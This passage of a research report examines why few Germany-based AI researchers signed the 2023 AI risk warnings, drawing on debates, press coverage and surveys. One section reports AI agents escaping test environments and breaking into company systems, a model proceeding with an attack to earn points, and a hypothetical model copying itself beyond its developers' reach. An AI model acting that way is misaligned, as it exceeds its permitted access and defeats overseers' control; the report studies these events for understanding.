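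Signatories had good replies to the practical points. Few companies would have had to pause, so enforcement would have been easier than Gasser suggested, though still not easy. The Future of Life Institute hadn't expected six months to be enough either. Gasser's alternative works well where developers can learn from their mistakes, as they can with a biased hiring program. It is less suitable for a permanent loss of control, because developers couldn't adjust the safeguards afterwards. The guides he listed mostly covered known problems such as bias, although he also mentioned newer methods for making large models safe.

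Gasser's views on regulation were close to those of the people he criticised. He wanted independent audits, red lines for uses such as autonomous weapons, and requirements that grow stricter as the possible harm increases. The letter had also called for public oversight of very capable systems. He advised its prominent signatories to press the United States Congress for legislation instead of seeking a pause.

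### After the agents broke out

Kersting next debated these questions at the Science Media Center on 25 August 2026, after AI agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other companies' systems. The other speakers were Geiping and Anne Lauscher, professor of trustworthy AI at the University of Hamburg. None of the three is among the Germany-based signatories of the extinction statement. The center published an automatic transcript with a warning about errors, so it is a more reliable guide to the speakers' positions than to their exact words.

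Kersting urged people to avoid both euphoria and alarmism. He said the ability that helps a layperson write useful software can also help a criminal write malware. The evidence for both harms and benefits, he said, was still at an early stage. He disliked the expression "breaking out" because it suggests that a system knows it is locked up. He said that in many of the incidents, the companies had greatly reduced their safety measures. He also reminded journalists that AI companies wanted to go public and earn money, but didn't claim that this explained everything.

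To make the point about safeguards, he imagined a car that goes through the wall during a crash test and hits a spectator. People would ask whether the precautions had been adequate, rather than marvel at how capable the car was.

Geiping thought the systems' abilities were part of the explanation. Six months earlier, he said, models could work on a problem only for hours, whereas the newer ones could search for security flaws for days or weeks. OpenAI had used a cheaper test environment than it should have, partly because nobody had imagined that a model could break it. To use Kersting's comparison, the wall had been strong enough for last year's cars. One can therefore blame the precautions and still worry about capability, because precautions that were adequate for one model may fail with the next.

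He also described how training can produce such behaviour. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for solving many tasks, and some models focus so much on the solution that they give too little weight to what is allowed. In records from Britain's AI safety institute, one model reasoned that it was in a simulation and could proceed with an attack. It then hesitated when its surroundings looked like the real internet, but went ahead because it could earn points.

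Geiping said developers can't simply stop using this kind of training, because it also produced the progress in mathematics. A model that can solve problems in any situation can also solve them where nobody wants it to. This is a better-supported version of the story that Heesen rejected in 2023, and it requires only a machine that pursues its task past a limit, not a malicious one. But the incidents don't support the story's ending. Geiping said they had caused no damage, although the attack on Hugging Face was probably a crime.

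When Geiping spoke of what the models were "motivated" to do, Kersting objected that motivation implies self-interest and some self-awareness, and that nobody knows whether the models have either. He added that Anthropic had turned down its safeguards and explicitly told its models to try to get out. Geiping offered to speak of instrumental goals instead, meaning steps useful for completing a task. The agents, he said, went onto the internet because it helped them with a test. He considered the difference largely one of wording that changed little about how the systems function.

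On safety, Geiping has the stronger argument. If an agent has entered a company's network, it doesn't help the company to learn that the agent had no inner wishes. Kersting's objection matters more for forecasts, because a system with a lasting interest in its own survival would be more dangerous than one that stops when its task ends. Lauscher likewise distinguished autonomy, which she expected to increase greatly, from consciousness or a will of one's own.

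Kersting's account of the Anthropic tests needs a correction. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, Anthropic said it had told the models they were in a simulation, but that a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The company had therefore made a mistake, as Kersting's crash-test comparison suggests. But Anthropic also judged the models' behaviour to be misaligned, because they dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

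The moderator asked Geiping what a real loss of control would look like. Geiping gave the example of a model that copies itself from its own server to a rented one, where its developers can no longer find it. He stressed that this was still hypothetical, but called it a question for the next year. As remedies, he discussed testing models on machines with no internet connection and monitoring what agents do. OpenAI had largely failed to monitor its agents in the Hugging Face case, partly because it was running so many at once. These measures cost money and time, and companies in a hurry often recognise such problems only afterwards.

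Lauscher said the danger comes from combining a capable model with tools, internet access and a particular task. In her view, a more capable model isn't automatically riskier, but people give it more to do. Alignment training works for most ordinary requests but fails in unusual cases, such as unfamiliar prompts or other languages, so companies also need filters and secure infrastructure. She welcomed OpenAI's openness about the incident but noted that it also brought the company publicity, and she called for more independent tests.

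Kersting complained mainly about Germany, which he compared to 84 million football coaches commenting from the sidelines. He said he wanted to play. He feared that constant talk of risk would leave Europe without good models for its own research. He has a stake in this argument, as the AI companies have in theirs. He told journalists in 2023 that he had invested in Aleph Alpha, and by 2026 he had helped develop a language model. But he also asked why anyone who feared that a system might do harm was allowed to connect it to the internet, and he argued strongly for a German AI safety institute.

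## Press coverage: how the warnings were reported

The Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung (FAZ), a leading German national newspaper, attributed the pause letter to a "Gruppe um Elon Musk" (group around Elon Musk). Its report, *Offener Brief von Tech-Größen*, lists nine signatories, none of whom worked in Germany. Other reports on the two warnings of 2023 also began with company heads and a few world-famous scientists. German journalists covered the warnings extensively, but several commentators dismissed them as advertising or as a distraction from present harms.

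### Whose names came first

The FAZ most likely published its report on 29 March. A course website at the University of Trieste has an undated copy, and the newspaper's web address at the foot confirms the outlet. The FAZ reported more than 1,000 signatories, and Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, reported a slightly higher figure for Fortune shortly after noon, German time, on 29 March. Der Spiegel and Die Zeit also covered the letter that day.

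The FAZ's headline gave Musk too large a role. He signed the letter, but staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote it. The article was more accurate, identifying the institute, translating the main demands and explaining that the letter didn't call for a halt to all AI development. It also mentioned Aleph Alpha as a German developer of large language models. But the FAZ quoted no critic or outside expert, so its readers couldn't tell whether anyone in Germany agreed with the letter.

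The table compares this report with five others. *Musk, Wozniak, Bengio* and *Existential risk* come from The Decoder, a technology news site, and another report comes from All About Industries, a trade publication. Graphic News' *Experten der Künstlichen Intelligenz warnen vor Auslöschung der Menschheit* (2023) is a short text accompanying a news graphic. DW published the remaining report on the day of the extinction statement.

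| Outlet | Warning | Names that came first |
|---|---|---|
| FAZ | Pause letter | Musk, Wozniak |
| The Decoder | Pause letter | Musk, Wozniak, Bengio |
| All About Industries | Pause letter | Musk, Wozniak, Bengio, Russell |
| DW | Extinction statement | Hinton, Bengio, Hassabis, Altman |
| The Decoder | Extinction statement | Altman, Hassabis, Amodei |
| Graphic News | Extinction statement | Altman, Hassabis, Amodei |

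None of these people worked in Germany, and the FAZ didn't mention a Germany-based signatory later in its article. DW and The Decoder didn't mention one in their reports on the extinction statement either. None of the three reports quoted a critic, although DW and The Decoder noted that Yann LeCun of Meta, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, had not signed.

DW's report on the pause letter quoted a critic, Johanna Björklund of Umeå University in Sweden. She said that such statements were meant to create hype, and she wanted more transparency instead of a pause.

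Journalists could easily have missed the German names. At least six people in Germany had signed the extinction statement by 31 May, and Graphic News put the total number of signatories at about 350. A random pick of ten names would have had about a 16 per cent chance of including at least one of the six. Reporters looked for famous names, which lowered the chance further. DW compiled its report from the agencies AFP, AP and Reuters, which had little reason to search the list for professors in Freiburg or Aachen. A German editor had more reason to look, but some of the six may have signed only after the first reports came out. DW's chief news anchor, Brent Goff, appears on a later copy of the list.

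Graphic News also called the signatories "executives", although many were professors. A reader who saw only that text would have taken the statement for an industry declaration.

This sample is small and hand-picked. It contains no full article from the Süddeutsche Zeitung, Die Zeit, Der Spiegel, the taz or tagesschau.de, and nothing from the local papers in Freiburg, Aachen and Saarbrücken, whose editors had the most reason to interview a local professor. It shows that some widely read reports left out the German signatories, but not that the whole German press did.

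### Dramatic warnings and sceptical commentary

In *Künstliche Intelligenz im medialen Diskurs*, Grittmann, Brink and Kann (2025) examined a much larger sample of 2,217 articles that nine national outlets, including all those missing from the table, had published in the year after ChatGPT's release. At least a third of each article had to be about AI. They found a cluster of reports about the pause letter and the debate on regulation that followed.

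Journalists adopted the letter's dramatic language. Die Welt and Die Zeit wrote about a loss of control, and the FAZ and Die Zeit wrote about the extinction of humanity. Writers also referred to *Terminator*, *The Matrix*, *Frankenstein* and Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice. All About Industries opened its report by asking whether the world was witnessing the birth of Skynet, the machine network in the *Terminator* films.

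Many of the articles that used such images then played them down. In April 2023 the Süddeutsche Zeitung wrote that visions of apocalypse and promises to save the world were both ultimately publicity for the AI industry. The day before the extinction statement came out, Die Zeit asked whether a warning letter without a clear course of action only worsened problems that some of its signatories had helped to create. In June the taz called the letter and the debate about it propagandistic.

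On 5 June, Die Zeit also published a sharper version of the objection that the warnings are a distraction. It quoted a person who argued that emphasising a hypothetical danger sends a message about whose suffering counts, because it makes the harm AI already does to marginalised groups seem less important than a threat that might one day reach the most privileged people in the world.

The suspicion that the warnings were advertising fits Altman better than professors such as Steland and Weickert. Reporters led with company heads, which probably made the suspicion look more plausible than the full list of signatories would have.

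The sceptical passages don't show how common this view was in the press. Grittmann and colleagues took them from about 600 articles that touched on social inequality, whose writers were more likely than other journalists to care about present harms. Brink and Grittmann, in *Diversität in der Berichterstattung über die sozialen Folgen Künstlicher Intelligenz*, analysed about 600 articles from the same period and the same number of outlets, so their findings are not independent confirmation. The Otto Brenner Stiftung, which published the study by Grittmann and colleagues, is the research foundation of the trade union IG Metall. It wanted to know whether journalists neglected social justice, and in its press release (Otto Brenner Stiftung, 2025) it criticised them for sometimes presenting AI's development as inevitable.

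Grittmann and colleagues also confuse the two warnings. They describe the pause letter as a call for a moratorium on AI research to prevent human extinction. But the letter asked only for a halt to the largest training runs, and the warning about extinction came from the later statement. If media researchers confused the two texts more than a year later, newspaper readers probably did too.

Some editors published the extinction statement without comment. The political monthly Blätter für deutsche und internationale Politik included it in a series of contemporary documents as *Wenn die KI weiter fortgeschritten ist, könnte sie katastrophale oder existenzielle Risiken* (2023) and attributed it simply to experts.

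### Who appeared in AI coverage

German interest in AI was already high when the warnings appeared. *Veröffentlichte Artikel über Künstliche Intelligenz*, published by the Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb), gives monthly counts of AI articles for the 34 print and online news outlets with the largest market shares. They averaged between 108 and 122 articles a month from 2020 to 2022. The number jumped to 365 in January 2023 and 552 in February, before either warning, then fell to 500 in March. It rose to 576 in April, after the pause letter, and to 674 in May. The extinction statement can explain very little of the May figure because it came out on 30 May. ChatGPT better explains most of the increase.

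Two content analyses counted who appeared in this coverage, and their results seem at first to contradict each other. The second is *Who dominates the discourse on text-generative artificial intelligence* (Lüders, Promies and colleagues, 2026).

| | Grittmann and colleagues | Lüders and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | December 2022 to November 2023 | November 2022 to 1 April 2024 |
| Articles | 2,217 on AI | 905 on text-generating AI |
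| Outlets | Nine national | Six national, four regional |
| What they counted | Mentions of people, organisations and groups | People quoted on language models |
| Business | 67% | 30% |
| Science | 13% | 30% |
| Politics | 18% | 12% |

The two studies' results differ mainly because they counted different things. Grittmann and colleagues used software to search for names and general terms, so every mention of Microsoft in an article about a new product counted toward the business share. OpenAI and Altman alone made up almost a fifth of all mentions. Lüders and colleagues used software to find personal names, then checked by hand who was quoted and about what. Companies were therefore mentioned far more often than scientists, but journalists quoted scientists about as often as company representatives.

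That balance depends on how one classifies scientists who work for organisations with their own interests, such as company laboratories. If they count as business, business has a 34 per cent share and science has 26 per cent.

Only 147 of the 372 scientists quoted, or 40 per cent, had what Lüders and colleagues call epistemic expertise, meaning that they study how the technology works. Their typical example is Kristian Kersting, who later debated Hoos. Another 92, such as lawyers, ethicists and psychologists, assessed the technology's consequences. Most of the Germany-based signatories whom the Center for AI Safety listed as AI scientists would belong to the first group.

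No scientist dominated the AI coverage in these newspapers. Lüders and colleagues found that 83 per cent of the people quoted appeared only once. Musk appeared 33 times and Altman 32, but each accounted for less than 3 per cent of the total. A single interview with a German signatory would have made little difference to these figures.

Lüders and colleagues suggest that the pause letter may have changed whom journalists quoted. Until March 2023, most were ordinary users, such as people who had tried ChatGPT at work. In April, users fell to 15 per cent of those quoted, while developers rose to 35 per cent and people assessing the consequences to 18 per cent. The change didn't last, and Lüders and colleagues consider their classification of expertise reliable enough only for tentative conclusions.

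Journalists had few reasons to call a German laboratory about ordinary research. In the larger study, research on AI models prompted only 2.8 per cent of articles, about 60 in a year, while 23.5 per cent were about company news such as products and appointments. On tagesschau.de, the website of Germany's main public television news programme, company news made up 44 per cent. Neither study counted signatories separately, and Lüders and colleagues couldn't include the FAZ or the Süddeutsche Zeitung. The studies therefore don't show whether any newspaper interviewed a German signatory about the warnings in 2023.

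### How journalists found their experts

The Science Media Center Germany makes this search easier by giving reporters quick access to researchers' assessments, especially when a disputed finding makes headlines. The German association of science journalists initiated the center, with money from the Klaus Tschira foundation. At its briefings, journalists submit questions in writing, and the center provides a recording and a transcript. Many newsrooms can therefore quote the same few people, so the center's choice of speakers has considerable influence.

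It included some of the signatories. Hutter contributed to its collection of comments in April 2023, and Hoos was the only signatory of the extinction statement among the four speakers at its AGI briefing in December.

Bastian Zimmermann, the technology editor of the Science Media Center Germany, moderated that briefing and opened it by justifying the decision to hold it. According to the center's transcript, he recalled that critics had often said the open letters obscured real problems with "diffuse" questions about the future. These problems included biased systems, poor working conditions for the people who label training data, and the market power of a few companies. He said the center believed the public debate had now advanced far enough for people to discuss AGI without reproaching themselves for obscuring these problems.

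His remark suggests that the distraction objection had made at least some science journalists hesitant about the subject. By his own account, the problems remained, and the companies' market power and lack of accountability had partly got worse. But the debate had changed, so an editor could now put AGI at the centre of a briefing without seeming to neglect everything else. The objection hadn't kept the warnings out of the news, and the articles Grittmann and colleagues examined suggest that it affected the tone of coverage more than the amount.

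The signatory and his critic largely agreed about press coverage. When Zimmermann asked how reporters could spot important developments early, Kersting told them that AI was an established science that took effort to understand, and advised them to build a network of researchers they could phone to ask privately whether a claim made sense. He and Hoos had founded an "AI club" for this purpose. Kersting also urged reporters to talk to more German researchers than the four on the panel. Hoos asked them to stop merely passing on sensational announcements from large companies.

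However, personal networks tend to lead reporters to people who are already well known, so they could easily miss a less prominent signatory such as Steland.

Universities and funders also promoted their own experts. The Humboldt Foundation introduced Hoos as a signatory in the first sentence of its interview, which none of the newspaper or agency reports in the sample did. TUM presented Urs Gasser as a critic on 3 April. In the introduction to his interview, its press office wrote that he would examine important questions from which the letter "deflects attention", and so stated as fact the objection that the letter was a distraction.

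On the day the extinction statement was published, The Decoder quoted a supporter, Charlotte Siegmann, who co-founded KIRA, a Berlin think tank that studies AI risks. She acknowledged that talk of AI ending humanity could sound like science fiction, but saw many reasons for concern: misuse, competition, ignorance, carelessness and the unsolved problem of controlling current and future systems. The one-sentence statement itself didn't explain how AI could become dangerous.

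### Coverage in 2025 and 2026

In January 2026 the business newspaper Handelsblatt published *It's time to get rid of the CEO* (Bomke, 2026), a long interview with Stuart Russell, another researcher from abroad, about the danger of losing control of AI. Bomke spoke to him at the DLD technology conference in Munich and introduced him as a technology optimist who had become a prominent voice of warning.

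Russell rejected the word "sceptic", saying that someone who makes sure nuclear reactors don't explode isn't sceptical about nuclear energy. He traced his concern to the 1994 first edition of his textbook, which ended with a chapter on what would happen if AI research succeeded. At the time, he thought dangerous systems were very far off and that researchers would find safeguards once the risks became apparent. During a sabbatical in Paris between 2012 and 2014, he realised that a plan for building AGI could emerge, although nobody had one yet. He then began to work on how people could stay in control.

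This account makes the warnings harder to dismiss as publicity for chatbots, because Russell's concern is much older than ChatGPT. The interview also let him explain his reasons, which the list of names in the FAZ's 2023 report had not done. But Bomke's choice of interviewee followed the same pattern, since Russell was a world-famous author who happened to be in Munich.

The Science Media Center offered journalists more local expertise. Hoos and Hagendorff spoke at its briefing in August 2025. A year later, all three speakers at its briefing on the AI break-ins worked in Germany.

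Germany-based researchers were thus readily available to reporters covering the break-ins. Most of them had not signed the extinction statement, so quoting them would not necessarily have brought the signatories' views into the news. How often newspapers used their comments is unknown, because both content analyses end more than two years before the break-ins and an expert who speaks at a briefing may never appear in print.

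## Surveys, funding and careers: why they stayed few

Disbelief alone doesn't explain why so few AI professors in Germany signed the extinction statement. In a large international survey in the autumn of 2023, at least four in ten AI researchers saw a 10 per cent or greater chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Only about 3 per cent of Germany's AI professors signed. The survey doesn't report results for Germany separately, but researchers there would have to be very different from those elsewhere for disbelief to explain the whole gap.

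There are other possible reasons so few signed. Perhaps nobody asked the rest, or they cared more about other things. People who worried about AI may have left Germany because they could not find posts there. Some may have shared the worry but disliked the text or the other signatories.

| Explanation | What one would expect to find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Belief | Researchers in Germany think a catastrophe very unlikely, and worry less than those in countries with more signatories |
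| Recruitment | Many worried researchers didn't sign, and signatures cluster among colleagues |
| Priorities | Leading researchers ask the government for other things |
| Funding and careers | Germany has little money and few posts for alignment, and people who want to work on it leave |
| Form | Researchers who reject a pause sign a text that doesn't demand one |
| Reputation | Researchers who share the worry stay away because of Elon Musk, Sam Altman or their colleagues' opinion |

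### Surveys of AI researchers

In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, wrote to about 18,500 people who had published at one of six leading AI venues the year before. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,778 responses, a rate of 15 per cent. The group offered 50 dollars for taking part and kept the invitation vague, so that people's views on risk wouldn't affect whether they answered. It gave each participant one of three questions about extinction to test how much the wording mattered.

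| What the participants had to estimate | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The probability of the same outcome because people are unable to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The probability of the first outcome within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

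The second question describes only one way the first outcome could happen, so its probability can't be higher, but its median answer was twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, but the most likely reason is that an outcome seems more plausible once people have a cause in mind. The figures are better read as rough expressions of concern than as forecasts.

Depending on the question, between 41 and 51 per cent of participants gave a probability of 10 per cent or more. Grace and colleagues published no results by country, but they sorted the answers by where participants had taken their first degree. The median was 5 per cent for both Europe and North America and 10 per cent for Asia. Participants with European first degrees were therefore no less worried than those with North American ones, although they may work anywhere. Frank Hutter and Maksym Andriushchenko are among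 the participants who agreed to be named, but their answers are anonymous.

If Germany's roughly 300 AI professors had answered like these participants, more than 120 would have given a figure of 10 per cent or more. Eight are known to have signed. People who ignored the survey may worry less than those who answered it, but even half that share would mean about 60 seriously concerned professors, most of whom are not known to have signed.

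The percentages are open to doubt. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of the risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. Estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of some rare events. The effect may be weaker among AI researchers, who are more used to numbers, but nobody has shown that it disappears. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* drew attention to another problem, the survey's connection with effective altruism, a movement that increasingly treats AI as a threat to humanity. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with ties to that movement, funded the survey. This is a reason to examine the questions closely, though it can't change what participants wrote.

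For a newer survey, in the summer of 2024, a team at University College London invited almost 100,000 people who had published AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses. Of those who named a country, 29 per cent worked in the European Union. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object that asking for a probability hides how uncertain researchers are and how much their views differ. They instead asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted 3,718 written answers by hand. Only 3 per cent named existential risk, fewer than named hype, and 4 per cent named alignment and control. Malicious use came first with 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and the loss of jobs.

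The 3 per cent in this survey matches the 3 per cent of German professors who signed only by coincidence. The extinction statement called the risk *a* global priority, and someone can agree with that while worrying most about misinformation. The two surveys are also more compatible than their headlines suggest, since 86 per cent of participants in the earlier one thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. Many AI researchers seem to regard catastrophe as one of several real dangers, and few regard it as the main one.

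O'Donovan and colleagues also compared researchers in Britain with the others and found no substantial differences on any major issue. Yet Britain had about three and a half times as many signatories per head as Germany. If British researchers hold much the same views as the others but signed more often, something other than belief probably explains part of the gap. The comparison isn't conclusive, because Britain may have more AI researchers per head, and it covered the survey's main themes rather than extinction alone.

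### The Aachen comparison

The best evidence about researchers in Germany comes from RWTH Aachen University. For *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues asked 119 academic AI experts, 77 of them from Germany, and 1,100 members of the German public to judge short statements about what AI will do within ten years. Participants rated how likely each statement was on a six-point scale, which the team converted to a range from −100 to +100. The converted values show only how far the average answer lies from the middle of the scale, and are not probabilities.

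| "In 10 years, AI ..." | Likelihood, experts | Likelihood, public | Personal risk, experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | 31 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | 18 | 44 |
| is more intelligent than humans | −6 | 18 | 16 |
| is misused by criminals | 91 | 68 | 78 |

The experts thought the destruction of humanity was the least likely of the 71 statements and misuse by criminals the most likely. This is the strongest support for the view that researchers in Germany didn't sign because they didn't share the worry.

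The result for loss of control is much weaker. The experts' average is almost exactly the third of six points, just on the unlikely side of the middle. Many of them must have considered it possible that people will lose control of AI by the mid-2030s. The statements also covered only the next ten years, so somebody who thinks AGI is a long way off, as Holger Hoos did, could rate humanity's destruction as certain not to happen and still sign.

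The risk ratings are harder to interpret. Experts gave AI that supervises people's private lives a personal risk of 65, twice the figure for AI that destroys humanity. Few people would consider surveillance worse than the destruction of humanity, so participants probably rated the latter lower because they doubted it would happen. Brauner and colleagues describe the answers more as emotional reactions than as considered judgements.

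The sample is also small. Each participant rated 15 of the 71 statements, so only about 25 experts judged each statement, perhaps 16 of them from Germany. The team recruited participants through its own contacts, published email addresses and recommendations. Half had five publications or fewer, and 11 reported only basic knowledge of AI. The study gives a reasonable idea of the mood among academics who work with AI, but it can't show how 300 professors would have answered.

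How much a researcher has read about the danger also seems to matter. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey, found that many AI experts knew little about basic AI safety ideas, and that those who knew least were also the least concerned. In the AI Impacts survey, people who had thought a great deal about the subject gave a median of 9 per cent for extinction or disempowerment, against 5 per cent for those who had thought little about it. Reading about the danger may make people worry, though it may also be that worried people read more. If reading does cause worry, a country with few safety researchers would produce fewer signatories even if its professors were no more sceptical by temperament.

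Surveys of people who already work on AI risk can't explain why so few German and Germany-based researchers endorsed the warnings. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected the judgements of 272 experts, at least 76 of them in Europe. Nearly all had worked on the subject for two years or more. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists as its first finding that many AI risks could have catastrophic outcomes. The experts' answers help to compare one AI risk with another, but they don't represent the professors of robotics and machine learning who didn't sign.

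### Requests and habits

If signatures spread through personal requests, many people who shared the concern would never have signed, which fits the surveys. Those who did sign would often know each other, which fits the clusters in Aachen and Freiburg, though the clusters don't prove it.

Response rates provide another test. Suppose somebody had emailed the extinction statement to all 300 AI professors, and 41 per cent of them were concerned enough to agree with it. If they had responded at the same rate as researchers did to the AI Impacts survey, about 18 would have signed. The London team, which offered no reward, got usable responses from only about 4 per cent of the people it invited. At that rate, five professors would have signed. Eight actually did, which is between the two estimates.

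This calculation is rough. Signing a one-sentence statement takes less time than filling in a questionnaire, but it's public, which may attract some people and deter others. A researcher who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of extinction may not agree that it should be a priority alongside nuclear war. Still, most people ignore most emails, including those they don't object to. This makes a low number of signatures less surprising than it first seems, and the high numbers in Toronto and Oxford more so.

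Researchers could sign up through a form on the Center for AI Safety's page without waiting for an email, but people who read about an appeal and agree with it usually do nothing further. They are more likely to sign when a respected colleague in their department asks them to, which would explain why a few departments have several names and most have none.

Only the invitations could prove this explanation. If the organisers wrote to a hundred professors in Germany and 92 declined or didn't reply, recruitment doesn't explain the low number of signatures, and belief or reputation becomes a more important explanation. If they wrote to only ten and eight signed, the response was remarkably good.

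### What the Humboldt Professors asked for

Four months after the extinction statement, the holders of Germany's best-funded research award had a chance to tell the government what mattered most to them. The Humboldt Foundation published the seven recommendations on which they agreed in Aachen in September 2023. They asked the government to:

1. fund a broad range of AI research, including cognitive science, social science and ethics
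2. make Germany technologically independent in AI, with national and European spending to match the United States and China
3. build computing and data centres specifically for AI
4. continue the Humboldt Professorships and attract more varied candidates, especially non-Germans
5. pay for AI projects that the European Research Council had judged worthy of support but couldn't afford
6. set up a body through which more AI researchers could advise ministers or state secretaries
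7. take advice from the Humboldt Professors themselves

In the document, the professors asked for money, computers and influence. They didn't mention extinction, loss of control, alignment or safety. They also didn't mention bias, disinformation or job losses, so they hadn't done what the critics of the warnings wanted and put present harms ahead of future ones.

One reason is that every professor present had to agree on the document. A paragraph about extinction would probably have divided them, whereas people who run laboratories don't tend to object to a new data centre. The group did include people who knew the subject. One of them, the philosopher Vincent C. Müller, had surveyed AI experts about superintelligence with Nick Bostrom years before.

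These priorities didn't prevent people from signing a warning. The foundation's document lists 20 supporters of the recommendations (19 according to university announcements), and three of them also signed the extinction statement. On either count, that is a far larger share than among AI professors in general. If a strong interest in research funding kept people from warning about AI, this group should have had a smaller share of signatories than the rest.

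A better explanation is that researchers can consider a problem important without feeling that they should work on it themselves. More than half the participants who answered Grace and colleagues' questions about alignment called it a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57 per cent thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they didn't generally consider it more valuable to work on today than other problems. Seventy per cent also wanted society to give safety research a higher priority, but the definition included interpreting models, formal proofs and policy research. A researcher could hold all these views and still spend their time on other work.

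### Did Germany neglect the subject?

The writer Karl von Wendt took a doctorate on AI in 1988, founded several companies and writes novels about the technology under the name Karl Olsberg. In *Künstliche Intelligenz außer Kontrolle?* ("Artificial intelligence out of control?"), an interview published in March 2024, he and Heil disagreed about how seriously Germany took the danger. Von Wendt said hardly anybody there did, while the subject was already high on the political agenda in the United States and Britain.

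Reinhard Heil, who studies the consequences of technology at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, disagreed. He pointed to many studies and statements on AI risks from his own field, the German Ethics Council and non-governmental organisations, but conceded that uncontrollable AI received less attention. Von Wendt replied that he had meant uncontrollable AI.

Heil and von Wendt largely agreed that Germany studied discrimination, surveillance and liability and paid much less attention to machines that nobody can stop, but they differed on whether this was a mistake. Heil called loss of control a very speculative possibility and asked why it should be urgent. Von Wendt compared an AI system to a building contractor. The client can't describe exactly what they want, the contractor has their own interests, and some defects appear only years later. He argued that all three problems are worse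 with AI, because people understand machines less well than they understand other people and can't sue a machine.

The comparison explains why an AI system might do the wrong thing. It explains less well why people might be unable to stop it, since clients often dismiss bad contractors. To explain that, von Wendt argued, as Fred Hamprecht had, that any system with a goal and a plan has a reason to avoid being switched off. Von Wendt admitted that GPT-4 and its contemporaries didn't make and pursue long-term plans of this kind.

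Heil was about to study the question himself, or had just begun. *Uncontrollable artificial intelligence*, from the Karlsruhe institute for technology assessment (ITAS), describes a project he led from 2024 to 2025 with funding from the federal research ministry. The ITAS researchers planned to review the literature, survey experts in several rounds and interview specialists about the situation in Germany. They also commissioned outside assessments of which abilities would make an AI uncontrollable, and whether people could prevent or control them.

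The project weakens von Wendt's complaint, because the government was paying for research on exactly the danger he described. It also partly supports him, because the work started only after the warnings of 2023 and dealt more with the debate than with AI systems themselves. Its main publication, *AI going rogue?* by Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, examines the unstated assumptions in 81 scholarly papers and calls the idea that AI could escape human control highly contested. That is useful, but it doesn't make any system safer. The expert survey might have filled the gap that the international surveys leave for Germany, but none of the publications ITAS lists mentions the survey in its title.

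Other German institutes asked experts about AI but not about extinction. In June 2023, three weeks after the extinction statement, the Berlin internet research institute HIIG presented the views of 72 international specialists on language models in science. According to its *Die Verantwortung der Wissenschaft* (2023), they expected more good than harm and worried mainly about disinformation. By November 2026, the psychologists in Jena had put the AI Impacts question on existential risk to 241 language models. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that almost all of them gave loss of control as the most likely cause. Because the models learned from human writing, their answers cannot replace a survey of researchers.

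### Money for safety research

Public money for AI in general was plentiful. The federal government's 2018 AI strategy set aside about three billion euros up to 2025, and a stimulus package raised the sum to five billion in 2020. A Humboldt Professorship is worth up to five million euros over five years, according to *AI*, a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology announcement (Hochschild, 2023).

It is unclear how much of the five billion paid for safety research, partly because that depends on how safety research is defined. André Platzer, one of the three Humboldt Professors who signed, holds a chair for the logic of autonomous dynamical systems and works on mathematical proofs that machines such as cars and aircraft will behave safely. Some of his five million euros might count under the broad definition in the AI Impacts survey, which includes formal proofs about AI, but probably none would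 under a definition limited to the alignment and control of highly capable models.

Thilo Hagendorff says that Germany has no professorship for AI safety in the narrow sense. If he is right, none of the 150 additional AI professorships that the government had helped to create by 2024 went to that field. Younger researchers have found support for safety work in Tübingen, where Jonas Geiping and Andriushchenko lead groups, but neither group existed when the two warnings came out.

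A lack of safety posts could reduce the number of signatories, because people whose job is to study a danger are more likely to warn about it, and their colleagues hear the arguments from them. But none of the eight academic signatories held a chair in AI safety, so a specialist post was not necessary for signing. The lack of posts may also be a result of the lack of concern, since a community that doesn't worry about loss of control has little reason to create professorships for it.

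Von Wendt also mentioned that during the negotiations on the EU's AI Act, Germany had wanted to leave foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, out of the regulation. He was relieved that this demand had apparently failed. The demand is consistent with the government wanting Germany to have its own AI companies, which was also the aim of the professors' second recommendation. It is little evidence of what researchers thought of the danger.

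### Careers abroad

Some researchers who trained in Germany work on alignment abroad. Jan Leike studied computer science in Freiburg and took his doctorate at the Australian National University. He then worked on alignment at DeepMind in London and at OpenAI, where he helped lead the team responsible for controlling AI systems more capable than people. He moved to Anthropic in 2024. Marius Hobbhahn did his doctoral research in Tübingen and then co-founded Apollo Research in London, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

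A list that sorts people by employer counts researchers who left Germany, such as Leike and Hobbhahn, as British or American, so it understates concern among people who trained in Germany. Emigration does less to explain why those who stayed didn't sign. Neither Leike nor Hobbhahn had been a professor in Germany, so their leaving removed no one from the 300. Emigration lowers the share of signatories among professors only if worried researchers leave more often than others, and two cases are too few to show that.

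The size of the gap also makes it hard to explain by emigration. To have as many signatories per head as Britain, Germany would have needed about 28 academics on the list instead of eight. Emigration would therefore have to account for some 20 future professors who would have signed. That isn't impossible over two decades, but the big AI companies hired most of their alignment researchers too recently, and too young, for many of them to have held German chairs by 2023.

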